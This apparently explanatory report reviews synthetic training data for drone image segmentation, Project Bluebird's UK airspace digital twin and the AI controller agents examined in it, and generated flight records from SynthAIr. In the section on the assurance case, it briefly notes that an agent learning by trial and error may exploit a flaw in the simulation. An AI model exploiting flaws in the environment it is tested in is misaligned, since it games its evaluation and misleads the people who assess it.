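Training on real data gave better results than training on synthetic data for every class. The gap was largest for roads, at 31 points without the contrast changes and 26 with them.

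### Near-duplicates and coarse labels

Rüter thinks that the numbers make the synthetic-trained networks look worse than they are, and gives two main reasons.

One explanation is that the real training and test images overlap in content. They come from different videos, but the drone often flies along the same main road, and Rüter found training images that show nearly the same view as test images. In those places, the real-trained network labelled the river and the street almost perfectly, which suggests that it had memorised them. This fits the large difference on roads. But Rüter neither counts the near-duplicates nor rescores the networks without them, so it is unknown how many of the 17.5 points they explain. He also acknowledges that a drone may operate in a region where somebody has already recorded data, in which case this advantage of real images is genuine.

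Near-duplicates can inflate the 67.0, but they cannot lower the 49.5. In an earlier experiment, the same network design scored 77.2 on synthetic test images and 46.2 on real ones after synthetic training. That transfer gap of 31 points does not involve the real-trained network at all. (The 77.2 is itself flattering, because the synthetic test images come from the same virtual valley as the training images.)

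His other reason is that people label more coarsely than game engines. A volunteer draws around the outline of a tree, while the engine labels every leaf and assigns the gaps between branches to whatever is behind them. A network trained on human labels learns to label coarsely too, which raises its score on the test. Before training, Rüter had filled in the gaps in the synthetic tree labels but had not made the building labels coarser.

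Coarse labels probably explain part of the loss on buildings, but they cannot explain most of the loss on roads. If a road is 10 pixels wide and the volunteer draws it 2 pixels too wide on each side, a network that labels the road perfectly still has an IoU of 10/14, or 71%, far above the 25% and 30% that these networks scored. In one of Rüter's example images, the network trained without contrast changes misses the street altogether. Greenery still lost about 11 points, even though he had made the tree labels coarser.

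He also argues that missing a small part of a person rarely matters if the system still detects the person. That is true, but a pixel-based score cannot distinguish a network that misses everybody's feet from one that misses a third of the people. For landing, a count of people missed entirely would be more useful. Three other networks in the thesis, all based on the Swin design, scored 0.0 on people in the drone images, yet their mean scores were between 35 and 40.

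### Which networks transfer best

The networks have two main parts. The backbone turns an image into features, and what Rüter calls the architecture turns the features into boxes or pixel labels. He first varied the backbone while keeping the architecture the same. These are four of the nine backbones he tried for the drogue, each with the training settings that gave the best score on real images:

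| Backbone | Weights in the detector | AP on synthetic images | AP on real images | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 41 million | 90.7 | 80.9 | 9.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 60 million | 90.7 | 80.9 | 9.8 |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 19 million | 77.9 | 77.2 | 0.7 |
| VGG-16 | 44 million | 88.5 | 70.5 | 18.0 |

VGG-16 scored almost as well as the ResNets on synthetic images but 10 points worse on real ones. MobileNet scored almost the same on both, partly because it had the lowest synthetic score of the nine networks.

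The transfer gap varied by 17.3 points across the nine backbones but by only 3.5 across four architectures with the same backbone. In the drone scenes, it varied by 27.8 points across backbones and by at most 13.4 across architectures. Rüter concludes that the backbone matters much more for transfer than the architecture. Some of the contrast arises because he compared more backbones than architectures, and a range tends to widen as more items are added. For the drogue, scores on real images varied more across architectures (64.9 to 80.9) than across backbones (70.5 to 80.9), though one weak architecture accounts for most of the wider range.

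Transformers, a newer family of networks that includes Swin, did not transfer better in general. In the drone scenes, ResNet-50, a design from 2015, scored 46.2 on real images, against 39.2 for the best transformer. In the street scenes, a transformer scored 58.0, against 54.5 for the best ResNet. He had expected transformers to transfer better because earlier research found that they rely more on shape and less on texture than older designs, and game engines tend to get shapes right and textures wrong.

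Larger networks made little difference with the drogue, where ResNets with 34, 50 and 101 layers scored 80.0, 80.9 and 80.9. In the drone scenes, larger Swin networks did slightly better, with the three sizes scoring 35.6, 38.2 and 39.2, but ResNet-101 did worse than ResNet-50. Rüter suggests that complicated scenes need larger networks, an explanation that fits the Swin results better than the ResNet results.

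### Changing colours, blur and contrast

Augmentation means altering training images at random so that a network sees more variety. Rüter tested 25 simple kinds, applying each to about half of the images. Only two raised the median score on real images in all three sets of scenes, and both change colours. ColorJitter, which varies brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, raised it by 4.8% in the drone scenes, 6.0% in the street scenes and 1.8% for the drogue. RGBShift, which shifts the red, green and blue values separately, raised it by 5.7%, 3.5% and 0.9%. (These are percentages of the original score, not points.)

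The altered images often look less realistic than the originals. Rüter therefore thinks they work as a kind of domain randomisation, which stops the network from relying on particular colours. This is easier than getting the game engine's colours right.

The medians are a poor guide to any one network, however. The ResNet-50 network that did best in the drone scenes lost 3.9% with ColorJitter and 10.3% with RGBShift. RGBShift reduced its score on people from 38.0 to 13.0, which accounts for about four-fifths of the overall loss. The network improved most, by 4.4%, with CLAHE, which evens out contrast in each small region of an image and is listed under contrast changes in the table of drone results. But CLAHE lowered the median score in both the street scenes and the drogue images.

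Even the 4.4% gain from CLAHE may be due to chance. The same network, with the same settings and no augmentation, scored 46.2 in one experiment and 49.5 in another, in which Rüter kept the best of three training runs. That 3.3-point difference is larger than the 2.1 points gained from CLAHE. The benefit of motion blur for the drogue is more convincing, because all three detectors he tested improved and most other kinds of blur helped too. There is also an obvious reason for the benefit, since the real drogue moves and sometimes looks blurred, while the rendered images are always sharp.

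The benefits of individual augmentations do not simply add up. When Rüter used all 25 together, the median score fell by 4% to 17%, depending on the scenes.

### How much real data the synthetic route used

The networks trained on synthetic data never learned from real images of a drogue or of the Ruralscapes valley, but they depended on real images in other ways.

Their backbones or whole networks had already been trained on large public collections of ordinary photographs. Labelled real images from the task then determined which version of each network to keep and when to stop training. For the drogue, these were the 518 images of the shortest approach. The detector trained on real images used the same 518, 414 for training and 104 for validation, so synthetic training saved no labelling in this comparison.

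Rüter also chose the training settings, and then motion blur and CLAHE, by their scores on the real test images. The selected networks' scores on those same images are therefore somewhat too high. A second real test set, used only for the final evaluation, would have avoided this.

He defends validating on real images because developers care about performance on them. This makes sense for a team that has a few hundred labelled real images. A team with none would have to choose by synthetic scores, and figures in the thesis allow an estimate of how much that might lower performance on real images. Of the nine drogue backbones, the one with the best synthetic score (92.2) scored 80.4 on real images, only half a point below the best. Of the fifteen backbones in the drone scenes, the one with the best synthetic score (82.0) scored 35.1 on real images, 11 points below the best. Both estimates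 may be too low, since he had already used real scores to choose each backbone's training settings.

The trend across all the networks is similar. A network that scored 10 points higher on synthetic images typically scored 8.4 points higher on real images of the drogue, but only 2.3 points higher in the drone scenes. So a team could probably develop a drogue detector with very few real images, if it had enough to test the detector. Choosing a network for the village scenes without real images would be close to guessing.

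### Finding somewhere for a drone to land

Low-altitude images can be used to check that nobody is standing where a drone is about to land. *Filling the Gaps* (2024), from Rüter's institute, considers a case where the operational design domain extends to an altitude of 103 metres but the real training images only go up to 70. The study compares three ways to fill the gap: shrinking and combining real photographs from lower altitudes, pasting cut-out people onto other aerial photographs, and rendering scenes in a simulator. Altered real photographs looked the most promising. They keep the real camera's colours and textures, but they only help when the missing condition is a simple change to a recorded one. Shrinking a photograph imitates higher altitude well, but there is no equally simple way to imitate fog.

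In *Synthetic-to-Real Pipeline for Safe Landing Zone Detection*, Banerjee and Faieghi (2026) rendered city scenes in Blender, a 3D graphics program, varying the layout, the sun's position and the camera's focus. They took a transformer already trained on real street scenes, trained it further on the synthetic images alone, and tested it on part of UAVid, a public set of real drone images.

On roads, Banerjee and Faieghi's network had a recall of 87% and a precision of 62%, which imply an IoU of about 57%. That is close to the 56% of Rüter's network trained on real images and about twice the score of his networks trained on synthetic images. But the test images are different, and city streets may be easier to label than village roads. Banerjee and Faieghi don't report a score on synthetic test images or a network trained on real drone images, so we can't tell how their network's score differs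 between synthetic and real images, or how it compares with one trained on real images.

A separate program picks a landing site from the pixel labels. It treats walkways and grass as safe, and roads too if there is no hazard nearby. It adds a 20-pixel margin around every hazard and then picks the centre of the largest circle that fits into the safe area. Banerjee and Faieghi argue that the margin makes up for the modest precision on roads. But the program can only add a margin around hazards that the network has found, so an obstacle mislabelled as road gets no margin and becomes part of a possible landing site. The network also sometimes confuses buildings with dark walkways in deep shadow, which is dangerous because walkways count as safe. Banerjee and Faieghi propose CLAHE as a remedy but have not tested it.

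Precision for small obstacles was 2.5%, meaning that human labellers had marked 39 of every 40 pixels the network classified as small obstacles as something else. Banerjee and Faieghi attribute this to coarse labels that leave out kerbs and similar objects. Like Rüter, they base their explanation on looking at images. In both studies, relabelling a few dozen test images in fine detail and scoring the networks again would show how much of the error comes from the labels.

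They also ran the whole system on video from a drone over suburbs, without landing the drone. The system chose a spot on open grass in 94% of frames. The largest circle falls in the largest open space, so even rough labels are usually enough to find a spot like this. The 94% figure is therefore weak evidence of whether the network would notice a person standing on that grass.

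## A digital twin of UK airspace and the AI controllers tested in it

Developers can score an image detector against labelled pictures, but they need a closed-loop simulation to test a program that does an air traffic controller's job, because a controller's instructions change the traffic.

Project Bluebird built the UK airspace twin for this purpose. The project is a partnership between NATS, which controls much of the UK's airspace, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. When the University of Exeter announced the £13.75 million project, the partners hoped to be the first in the world to have an AI system control part of the airspace in live trials. The published trials of the project's AI controllers, or agents, have so far involved only virtual aircraft. Two agents have taken an adapted version of NATS's examination for trainees, and neither has passed.

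### Radar, clearances, flight plans and weather

The twin covers the airspace of the London Area Control Centre between 19,500 and 66,000 feet, where aircraft cruise, finish their climbs or begin their descents. NATS divides this airspace into 32 sectors and merges them to balance the workload, so 5 to 15 are usually active. One controller normally gives the instructions, or clearances, in each active sector. A second often helps by arranging with neighbouring sectors where and at what height aircraft will cross the boundary. Any two aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically.

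Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, describe the data behind the twin, which covers over 20 million flights since 2016:

- Radar tracks give each aircraft's position, altitude, heading and speed about every 6 seconds.
- NATS's control system supplies the clearances with their times, the flight plans, the sector layout and the agreements between sectors.
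- Met Office forecasts, issued every three hours, reproduce what controllers knew about the weather at the time.
- A European weather archive, ERA5, gives hourly estimates of what the wind actually was, computed afterwards from observations.

The records contain errors that matter in a simulation. Keane and colleagues cite "descend when ready" logged as "descend now", which would make a simulated aircraft descend too early. The team can't feasibly check the voice recordings of millions of flights, so it uses radar tracks to measure how long each pilot waited before descending and relabels the clearance accordingly. This should fix most cases, but a pilot who was slow to obey "descend now" may look the same on radar as one told to "descend when ready".

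### Replayed and simulated aircraft

A user chooses one or more sectors to simulate. Aircraft follow their recorded tracks until they come under the control of a simulated sector. The twin then computes their movement until they leave the airspace. An agent or a person can give these aircraft eleven kinds of clearance, such as a new heading, height or speed. The twin does not yet support holding patterns, and it treats an instruction not to exceed a certain speed as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed.

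A simple program simulates the pilot and can delay its response to each clearance. Agents can look up a wind forecast but not the "true" wind that moves the aircraft.

The twin runs the whole airspace at about 10 times real speed, a single sector at about 50 times, and the simplest scenarios at up to 200 times. The speed matters for reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error over many thousands of simulated hours. At 50 times real speed, 10,000 hours of traffic take a little over eight days.

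### From one predicted descent to many

Controllers do not know an aircraft's exact weight or how its pilot prefers to descend, so two aircraft that look identical on radar can come down quite differently. The industry's standard performance model, BADA, ignores this variation. For each aircraft type it has one set of values for speed, thrust and drag at each height, and it computes the rate of climb or descent from an energy balance:

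dh/dt = [(T − ΔT)/T] × [(F − D) × V/(m × g)] × f

Here F is thrust, D is drag, V is speed through the air, m is the aircraft's mass and g is acceleration due to gravity. The first bracket corrects for air temperature, and f determines how much of the energy goes into changing height instead of speed. Suppose a 60,000-kilogram aircraft flies at 200 metres per second with 30,000 newtons more drag than thrust. If the first bracket and f are both 1, it descends at 10.2 metres per second, or about 2,000 feet per minute. With another 5,000 newtons of drag, it descends at about 2,340 feet per minute.

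Project Bluebird keeps this equation but replaces BADA's fixed values with values drawn from a distribution fitted to past flights. For descents, the method works as follows:

1. For one aircraft type, the team takes past descents and represents each by two curves, one of drag against altitude and one of airspeed against altitude.
2. It computes the average of each kind of curve. A statistical method, functional principal component analysis, then finds the few shapes that best describe how individual flights depart from the average.
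3. The drag curve of any flight is then approximately D(h) = μ(h) + α₁φ₁(h) + α₂φ₂(h) + …, where μ is the average curve, the φs are the shapes and the αs are that flight's weights. The airspeed curve has the same form, with its own average, shapes and weights.
4. The team fits a joint probability distribution to the weights. If fast descents tend to go with high drag, the distribution preserves the link.
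5. For each new simulated aircraft, the program draws one set of weights, builds the two curves and solves the energy equation to get the descent.

Climbs work the same way, with thrust in place of drag. For level flight, the program draws a cruising speed from those in the records. When all the weights are zero, the model uses the average curves to make a single prediction, which the team calls mean-mode.

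The equation keeps the results physically plausible, and the random weights stop an agent from memorising one trajectory for each type of aircraft. Domain randomisation has a similar purpose, but here the amount of variation comes from real flights instead of a developer's guess.

Pepper and colleagues say the distribution of weights is a Gaussian mixture, a sum of several bell curves, but Keane and colleagues say the current version uses a single multivariate Gaussian. If one airline usually descends at 260 knots and another at 300, a mixture can have a peak at each speed, whereas a single bell curve would put most simulated aircraft near 280, a speed neither airline usually uses.

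### Checks on descending Boeing 737-800s

The Boeing 737-800 is the most common aircraft in this airspace, and descents are the hardest phase of flight to model because they vary so much with airline and local procedures. The team compared simulated descents with real ones that it had kept out of training. Keane and colleagues report these distances between the two distributions:

| Quantity | Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance | Wasserstein distance |
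|---|---|---|
| Time to bottom of descent | 0.158 | 31.8 seconds |
| Airspeed, upper part of descent | 0.159 | 2.73 knots |
| Airspeed, lower part of descent | 0.149 | 4.49 knots |
| Rate of descent, upper part | 0.145 | 180 feet per minute |
| Rate of descent, lower part | 0.149 | 187 feet per minute |

The first row means that, at some point, the shares of real and simulated aircraft that have finished descending differ by 15.8 percentage points, for instance 50% against 66%. When the real and simulated descents are paired in order from quickest to slowest, their durations differ by an average of 31.8 seconds. An aircraft descending at 2,000 feet per minute loses about 1,060 feet in that time, slightly more than the vertical separation minimum.

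Nobody has set a pass mark for these distances. Keane and colleagues begin by checking whether the curves look alike and whether a new version of the model improves on the last. The mismatch is unlikely to be due to chance. If each set contained 150 independent flights, chance would produce a distance as large as 0.158 only about one time in twenty, and the test set for the most common type is probably much larger.

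In a second check, Pepper and colleagues compared mean-mode with BADA. They started both from the recorded positions, routes and clearances of one week's traffic and measured the errors for descending 737-800s. The mean airspeed error was 16.77 knots for mean-mode and 22.95 knots for BADA. The mean error in rate of descent was 566 feet per minute for mean-mode and 1,009 for BADA.

The twin should be more accurate than BADA here, because its model was trained on local traffic, while BADA's values come from reference data for each aircraft type. The remaining error is large for a controller. An error of 566 feet per minute, if it stayed in the same direction, would use up the 1,000 feet of vertical separation in 1 minute 46 seconds. BADA's average error would do so in just under a minute.

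The test week, which began on 1 July 2019, falls within the training period that Keane and colleagues give, July to September 2019. Pepper and colleagues do not say whether they kept that week's flights out of training. Memorisation is a minor worry, because a single flight barely changes an average over many. But the test covers the same summer as the training data, and so probably much the same procedures and airline habits. A winter week from 2025 would have been a harder test, and the project's records should include one.

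For an agent that has to allow for uncertainty, calibration matters more than either check. If the model gives a range of heights that should contain 95% of aircraft, about 95% of real aircraft should fall inside it. Keane and colleagues list this test among the evidence to collect but report no result. *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions* (2026) already uses the twin's model to draw a cone of possible heights for each aircraft over the next four minutes, to help identify aircraft that could affect each other. If the cones are too narrow, a tool like this will miss some pairs that a controller should be watching.

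### Copying the training college's simulator

The twin also reproduces the exercises that NATS uses to train controllers, which are set in a fictional sector called Medway. A separate trajectory program for these exercises copies the training college's simulator. To check the copy, Pepper and colleagues took logs of trainees doing 31 practice exercises, gave the twin's aircraft the same clearances at the same times, and compared their positions with those in the logs every 6 seconds.

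Instructors suggested limits of 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically, below which a mismatch was unlikely to change which aircraft came into conflict. The average errors in all 31 exercises were well below both limits. An exercise with a low average can still contain a few aircraft with large errors, so the figures for individual aircraft are more informative. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that 100%, 97.9% and 92.1% of aircraft were within the limits in the three examination exercises. The team checked the other aircraft by hand and concluded that none of their errors would create or remove a conflict.

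The check by hand was necessary because the limits are exactly half the separation minimum. If two aircraft were each almost 2.5 nautical miles out of place in opposite directions, the distance between them could be wrong by almost the full 5 nautical miles. This should be rare, since average horizontal errors in the examination exercises were only about a quarter of a nautical mile. The comparison is between two simulators, so it shows that an agent gets nearly the same exercise as a trainee but does not measure how closely either simulator resembles real traffic.

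### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a top-level claim about a system to the evidence for it. Safety engineers have used such cases for decades. Keane and colleagues are writing one for the twin, with the top-level claim that it is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses, meaning the training and testing of agents. They divide the argument into four parts:

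1. The stored data match the real world.
2. The twin's representation and replay match the stored data.
3. The predicted trajectories match the replay.
4. The connection to the agents and the tools for assessing them work well enough.

This order lets the team trace an error to its source. If a replayed aircraft is already in the wrong place, the trajectory model did not cause the error. But each part relies on those before it, so an undetected error in the stored data would make the later comparisons misleading.

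Each part contains narrower claims, each with its evidence, assumptions and reasons. One claim is that the model reproduces the variety of real 737-800 descents, and the evidence is the table of distances above. The assumptions are that airspeed, descent rate and descent time are the right quantities to compare, that these two distances are suitable measures, and that there is no fixed threshold for failure. The last assumption is the weak point of the claim, and the team states it openly.

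The twin can use a language model to create traffic scenarios from written requests, on a simplified map with points 20 nautical miles apart. Keane and colleagues require a perfect score on tests of whether a scenario has the requested number of aircraft, routes and crossings. GPT-5 achieved this when a program flagged its mistakes and it could try again. These tests show that the language model follows requests, but they don't measure whether its scenarios resemble real traffic. The team describes a method for testing that but gives no results.

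Keane and colleagues do not yet claim that the twin is assured for its intended use. They describe the case as a map of the evidence they still have to produce and the thresholds it must meet. The case covers only accuracy and realism, leaving safety for later, and assumes that the twin can be assured separately from the agents. They acknowledge that this assumption may fail, because an agent and the twin together could behave in ways that tests of each alone would not reveal. For example, an agent that learns by trial and error may find and exploit a flaw in the simulation.

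### An examination for human trainees

New NATS trainees take a five-month basic course with about 30 practice exercises, followed by examination exercises they have not seen before. Carvell and colleagues adapted the course for agents. Developers could run their agents on the practice exercises as often as they liked, but the team kept the examination exercises as a hidden test.

Each agent controlled three examination exercises of 30 minutes while an instructor watched. For each one, the instructor wrote a report and graded four competencies on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved":

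- Safety means keeping aircraft apart by a method that would still work if the controller gave no further instructions.
- Controlling covers headings, climbs and descents that suit the aircraft and the sector.
- Planning means spotting conflicts early and dealing with them in a sensible order.
- Coordination means delivering each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed place and height.

A separate assessor then read all the reports and marked each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass. There is no fixed pass mark, and candidates rarely fail for isolated mistakes but can fail for repeated ones.

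These grades depend on judgement, so Carvell and colleagues tested whether instructors agree. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between two instructors was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. This is far above chance, and instructors were about as consistent on agents as on people. However, one instructor's ranking explains only about a third of the variation in another's (0.59² = 0.35), although Carvell and colleagues call the agreement strong. The examination should be more reliable than any single grade because it uses three exercises and a separate assessor.

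### Hawk and Falcon

One candidate, Hawk, follows a decision tree that its developers wrote after interviewing controllers. It first looks for conflicts, then tries to shorten routes and get aircraft to their cruising heights. The other, Falcon, gives every aircraft a planned path of points and heights. It improves all the paths together by generating random variations and favouring those that are safe and efficient and that reach the agreed exit.

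| Agent and trial | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

Pepper and colleagues write that Hawk's second result puts it close to a pass. Hawk was one competency short, but that competency was safety, which Carvell and colleagues call the core of the job.

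The safety grades also show why the examination needs human assessors. Neither agent let two aircraft get closer than the minimum separation in the exercises that the assessors' published comments describe, so a program that only counted losses of separation would have given both full marks. But the assessor recorded one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation by Hawk, and several situations in which Falcon had not ensured it. For example, an agent might clear one aircraft to climb through another's height because it predicts that they will pass 6 miles apart. They will stay separated if the prediction is right, but a slow pilot or an unexpected wind could bring them too close. Trainees learn to prevent this by stopping the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until the two have passed.

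Hawk improved between January and August, at least in coordination. Three aircraft missed their agreed heights in January and none did in August, a count that doesn't depend on an instructor's judgment. But the August exercises may not have been new to Hawk's developers. Carvell and colleagues describe only three examination exercises, so Hawk probably faced the same ones both times, and its developers had used the assessor's comments to revise it in between. Keane and colleagues mention twelve versions of the examination, so a test on unseen exercises should be possible.

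Richard Cannon, who leads the project at NATS, gave another reason for the January failures. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by the air navigation providers' association CANSO, he said the team had limited how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with an examination in real time, and that it then struggled with long-term planning. He attributed its failure to processing power rather than its logic and planned to enter it again later in the year. He did not name the agent. It may have been Falcon, but Carvell and colleagues report no second attempt by Falcon that would test his explanation.

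One candidate follows written rules, and the other searches for a good plan each time. Neither is a machine-learning model trained on the twin's data. The project has also built reinforcement-learning agents, but the published examination results do not include them. The trials show that the twin helps developers find and fix an agent's faults, but not yet whether an agent that learned in the twin would control real traffic well.

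More recent observations are also mixed. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had controllers comment aloud while watching Hawk and Falcon handle simulated traffic. The controllers often judged that both agents fell short of good controlling. In one case, Hawk treated an aircraft as a risk because it was catching up with another at 12 knots, or one nautical mile every five minutes. The controllers considered this irrelevant. Hawk also kept another aircraft on assigned headings long after it could have returned to its own route. The findings are preliminary, and Procter and colleagues do not say how many controllers took part. Still, the findings suggest that Hawk can be too cautious in one situation and not careful enough in another, so its developers cannot correct it just by widening its safety margins.

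### What the examination and the twin leave out

The aircraft in the examination flew as they do in the college's simulator, where the same clearance always produces the same trajectory, instead of using the probabilistic model. Instructors marked agents down for leaving no margin for uncertainty, but the exercises contained little of the uncertainty that would have exposed the mistake. Carvell and colleagues plan future exercises with the probabilistic model. Running each one a few hundred times with different random draws would show how often too small a margin leads to a loss of separation.

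Carvell and colleagues also left communication out of the assessment, because agents send their clearances as data instead of speaking. Trainees speak to people who play the pilots, and are graded partly on using clear and correct phrases. The twin can delay a pilot's response or alter a clearance to imitate a misunderstanding, but an agent does not have to wait for a busy frequency to clear or notice that a pilot has read back the wrong height.

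Emergencies are rare in the twin. Users have to set up radio failures, intrusions into the airspace and losses of cabin pressure by hand, and the team intends to leave emergency, military and police aircraft out of its historical data. The team trained the trajectory model only on descents faster than 500 feet per minute, the UK minimum, so it has no examples of slower ones. Designers of collision-avoidance systems generate dangerous situations with encounter models, which describe statistically how aircraft come close to each other, but the twin has no equivalent yet.

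Replayed traffic cannot react to the agent's decisions. If the agent gives an aircraft a shortcut, the aircraft might leave the simulated sector a minute earlier than it did in reality. At 450 knots, it would then be 7.5 nautical miles ahead of its recorded position, which is more than the separation minimum. Aircraft in the next sector still follow their recorded tracks, so the twin may show a conflict that a real controller would have prevented. An overloaded human controller can also ask a neighbouring sector to delay some incoming aircraft, but replayed aircraft enter the sector on schedule however badly the agent is performing.

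Human controllers partly solve this problem, because the twin lets them control neighbouring sectors alongside an agent. Karp and Iannotta reported in the magazine *Aerospace America* that, in an earlier trial with historical traffic, an agent controlled the London Middle sector while human controllers directed the sector above it. The Turing Institute called the results promising but gave no figures. Controllers have also found errors that a statistical comparison could miss, such as a sector with the wrong shape and aircraft entering where real aircraft never would.

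Human controllers of neighbouring sectors also adapt to one another. *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) reports observations from two UK control rooms, where controllers used more shortcuts and unspoken agreements with colleagues they knew well, and worked more formally and cautiously with newcomers. In the examination, the agreements between sectors were fixed in advance, so an agent never had to negotiate one.

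The same study describes two likely uses for agents. An agent could control a sector while a person supervises, or it could suggest clearances for a person to accept or reject. The examination tested an agent working alone, so it did not measure either use. Procter and Rouncefield also warn that people who only supervise could lose their skills. UK controllers must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to keep their qualification for a sector.

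### The live shadow trial

In a shadow trial, a system receives live data and makes decisions, but nobody acts on them. Project Bluebird planned one for 2026, which Karp and Iannotta described before Easter 2025. Flight data would leave the operations room through a one-way connection, and an agent would give instructions to virtual copies of the aircraft in the twin. The team would compare the agent's performance with that of the human controllers, who would direct the real aircraft as usual.

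As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report that the trial has taken place. In January 2026, Pepper and colleagues listed a live data feed among the twin's sources, while Keane and colleagues wrote that the project had recently gained access to the feed and was still developing the ability to use it. NATS did not mention a trial when it announced two awards for the project in March. The two November studies of controllers' views on agents describe only simulated exercises and observations of existing control rooms, and Procter and Rouncefield write that the details of any deployment remain unspecified. According to Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers*, the project was due to end in 2026.

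Other parts of the project have gone ahead. In autumn 2025, NATS used a platform based on the twin to assess applicants for controller training (NATS, 2026). Project Bluebird has also released an open-source version of the twin, *BluebirdATC*, and announced a competition for agents. Outside researchers can use this version to compare agents, but they probably cannot repeat the 737-800 checks because Pepper and colleagues planned to leave out proprietary and licensed components.

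A shadow trial would test several things that replaying historical data cannot. Live data can arrive late, incomplete or in a different format, and the agent would have to handle whatever happened that day. The twin would also have to use forecast winds, which could make its predictions less accurate than in the test against BADA, where it used ERA5 estimates made after the event.

But a shadow trial would still depend on the twin. Suppose the agent turns a virtual aircraft 20 degrees left and the real controller leaves the real one on course. At 450 knots, the two are about 13 nautical miles apart after five minutes. From then on, the twin's prediction is the only evidence of whether the agent's decision would have worked, because radar tracks only the real aircraft. A team could reset the virtual traffic to match the real traffic every few minutes and compare only the agent's next decision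 with the controller's. This would keep the comparison close to reality but never test the agent's longer plans. The team could test those plans by letting the virtual traffic run on, but the results would rely more on the trajectory model with every minute.

The trial could also provide a better check of the trajectory model. Whenever the agent and the controller gave an aircraft the same clearance at about the same time, the team could compare the twin's prediction with what the real aircraft did next. But those cases would mostly be routine, so the model would remain untested on the unusual instructions for which a simulation is most useful.

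## Generated flight and airport records

The UK airspace twin computes an aircraft's descent from the forces acting on it. A generative model of flight records instead reproduces patterns from past records, such as which airlines, airports, times and delays tend to occur together, without modelling the physics. If fog delayed flights in the original records, similar delays appear in the generated ones. But the model doesn't represent the fog itself, so it can't be used to simulate the same fog at another airport.

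SynthAIr, a European research project, tried this approach on six tasks: predicting turnaround times, delays, security queues and diversions, filling in missing schedules, and generating flight paths. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF coordinated the project, working with Delft University of Technology, the company Deep Blue and Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic. It ran from September 2023 to February 2026 and cost €1.2 million, according to the funder's project page, SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SynthAIr*. In *How we trained aviation AI on data that never existed*, Ruocco, Ragosta and Spitieris (2026) place all the results at the lowest level of technological readiness, meaning they are scientific findings rather than operational tools.

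### Building a flight one token at a time

The project's best generator of flight records, REaLTabFormer, uses the design of GPT-2, an early language model. Murad and Ruocco describe how it works:

1. A program converts each flight into a sequence of tokens, the small units that a language model processes. An airline or airport becomes one token. Numbers become single digits, so a delay of 27 minutes becomes a 2 and a 7.
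2. The model learns to predict each token from those before it. The training loss is the sum of −log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) over the tokens. A correct digit to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6.
3. During training, the program hides a random 10% of the tokens, which makes it harder for the model to memorise whole records.
4. After every five passes through the data, the program compares generated records with real ones. It stops training if they fail the comparison twice in a row.
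5. To generate a flight, the model draws one token at a time from its predicted probabilities. The program blocks values that do not exist in that column, such as an invented airport code.

The digits of the delay can therefore depend on the airline, the airport and the hour together. The simplest generator in the study, a Gaussian copula, cannot represent this combined dependence. It transforms every column into a bell curve and stores one correlation for each pair of columns. This requires numbering the airports, and a single correlation between airport number and delay can only capture a tendency for delays to rise or fall as the number increases.

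A model that cannot generate invalid values can still combine valid ones in invalid ways. Aly and Sharpanskykh generated 60,000 US flights with a tabular variational autoencoder (TVAE), a model trained to compress records into a few numbers and rebuild them. They then deleted every flight on a route that did not exist in the real data, which left only 24,422 flights in one set-up and 51,685 in the best one. Another set-up produced no delayed departures. Even in the best set-up, some flights had air times out of proportion to the distance.

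Generated flight paths have the same problem. Ruocco and colleagues report that the project's path generator scored 274 times better than the previous best on the Fréchet Inception Distance, the resemblance measure described earlier for runway images. The team also ran the paths through an open-source traffic simulator, but Ruocco and colleagues still list keeping generated flights within aircraft performance limits as an unsolved problem.

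### Train on synthetic, test on real

In the project's main test of usefulness, researchers set aside some real records and train the generator on the rest. They then train two identical predictors, one on the same real records as the generator and one on generated records, and test both on the records they set aside. The gap in performance is the training-source difference defined earlier.

Many of the results use R², the share of variation that a predictor explains. A perfect predictor scores 1, one that always guesses the average scores 0, and one that does worse than that has a negative score.

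Murad and Ruocco combine R² with the typical size of the errors (the root mean square error, RMSE) in a utility score:

U = ½ × [min(RMSE_real / RMSE_generated, 1) + min(R²_generated / R²_real, 1)]

The following scores are averages of U over five kinds of predictor. REaLTabFormer scored 97% for turnaround times, 96% for departure delays and 95% for arrival delays. TabSyn, a generator that gradually turns random noise into records, scored 93%, 76% and 64% on the same tasks. The copula scored between 42% and 56%.

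These percentages make the synthetic flights look more useful than they are. The best predictor of departure delays trained on real data had an R² of 0.36, and compared with it, always guessing the average delay would get a utility score of 40%. The copula's flights were therefore little more useful than knowing the average delay. By the same calculation, TabSyn's 76% corresponds to an R² of about 0.22 and REaLTabFormer's 96% to about 0.34. So REaLTabFormer's result is good, and its lead over TabSyn is larger than it appears from the scores.

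A simple classifier also distinguished TabSyn's flights from real ones slightly less well than it did REaLTabFormer's, so a developer who chose a generator by that test would have picked TabSyn, the less useful one.

The team split the flights at random and included the month and day in the predictors' inputs, which probably made all the predictors look better than they are. If fog closed an airport on 12 December 2019, about four-fifths of that day's flights were in the training data, so a predictor could learn that the date was a bad one. Nobody planning next December's flights has that information. The comparison between real and generated data may still be fair, since both predictors had this advantage, but testing on a later year would give a better measure of how useful each one is.

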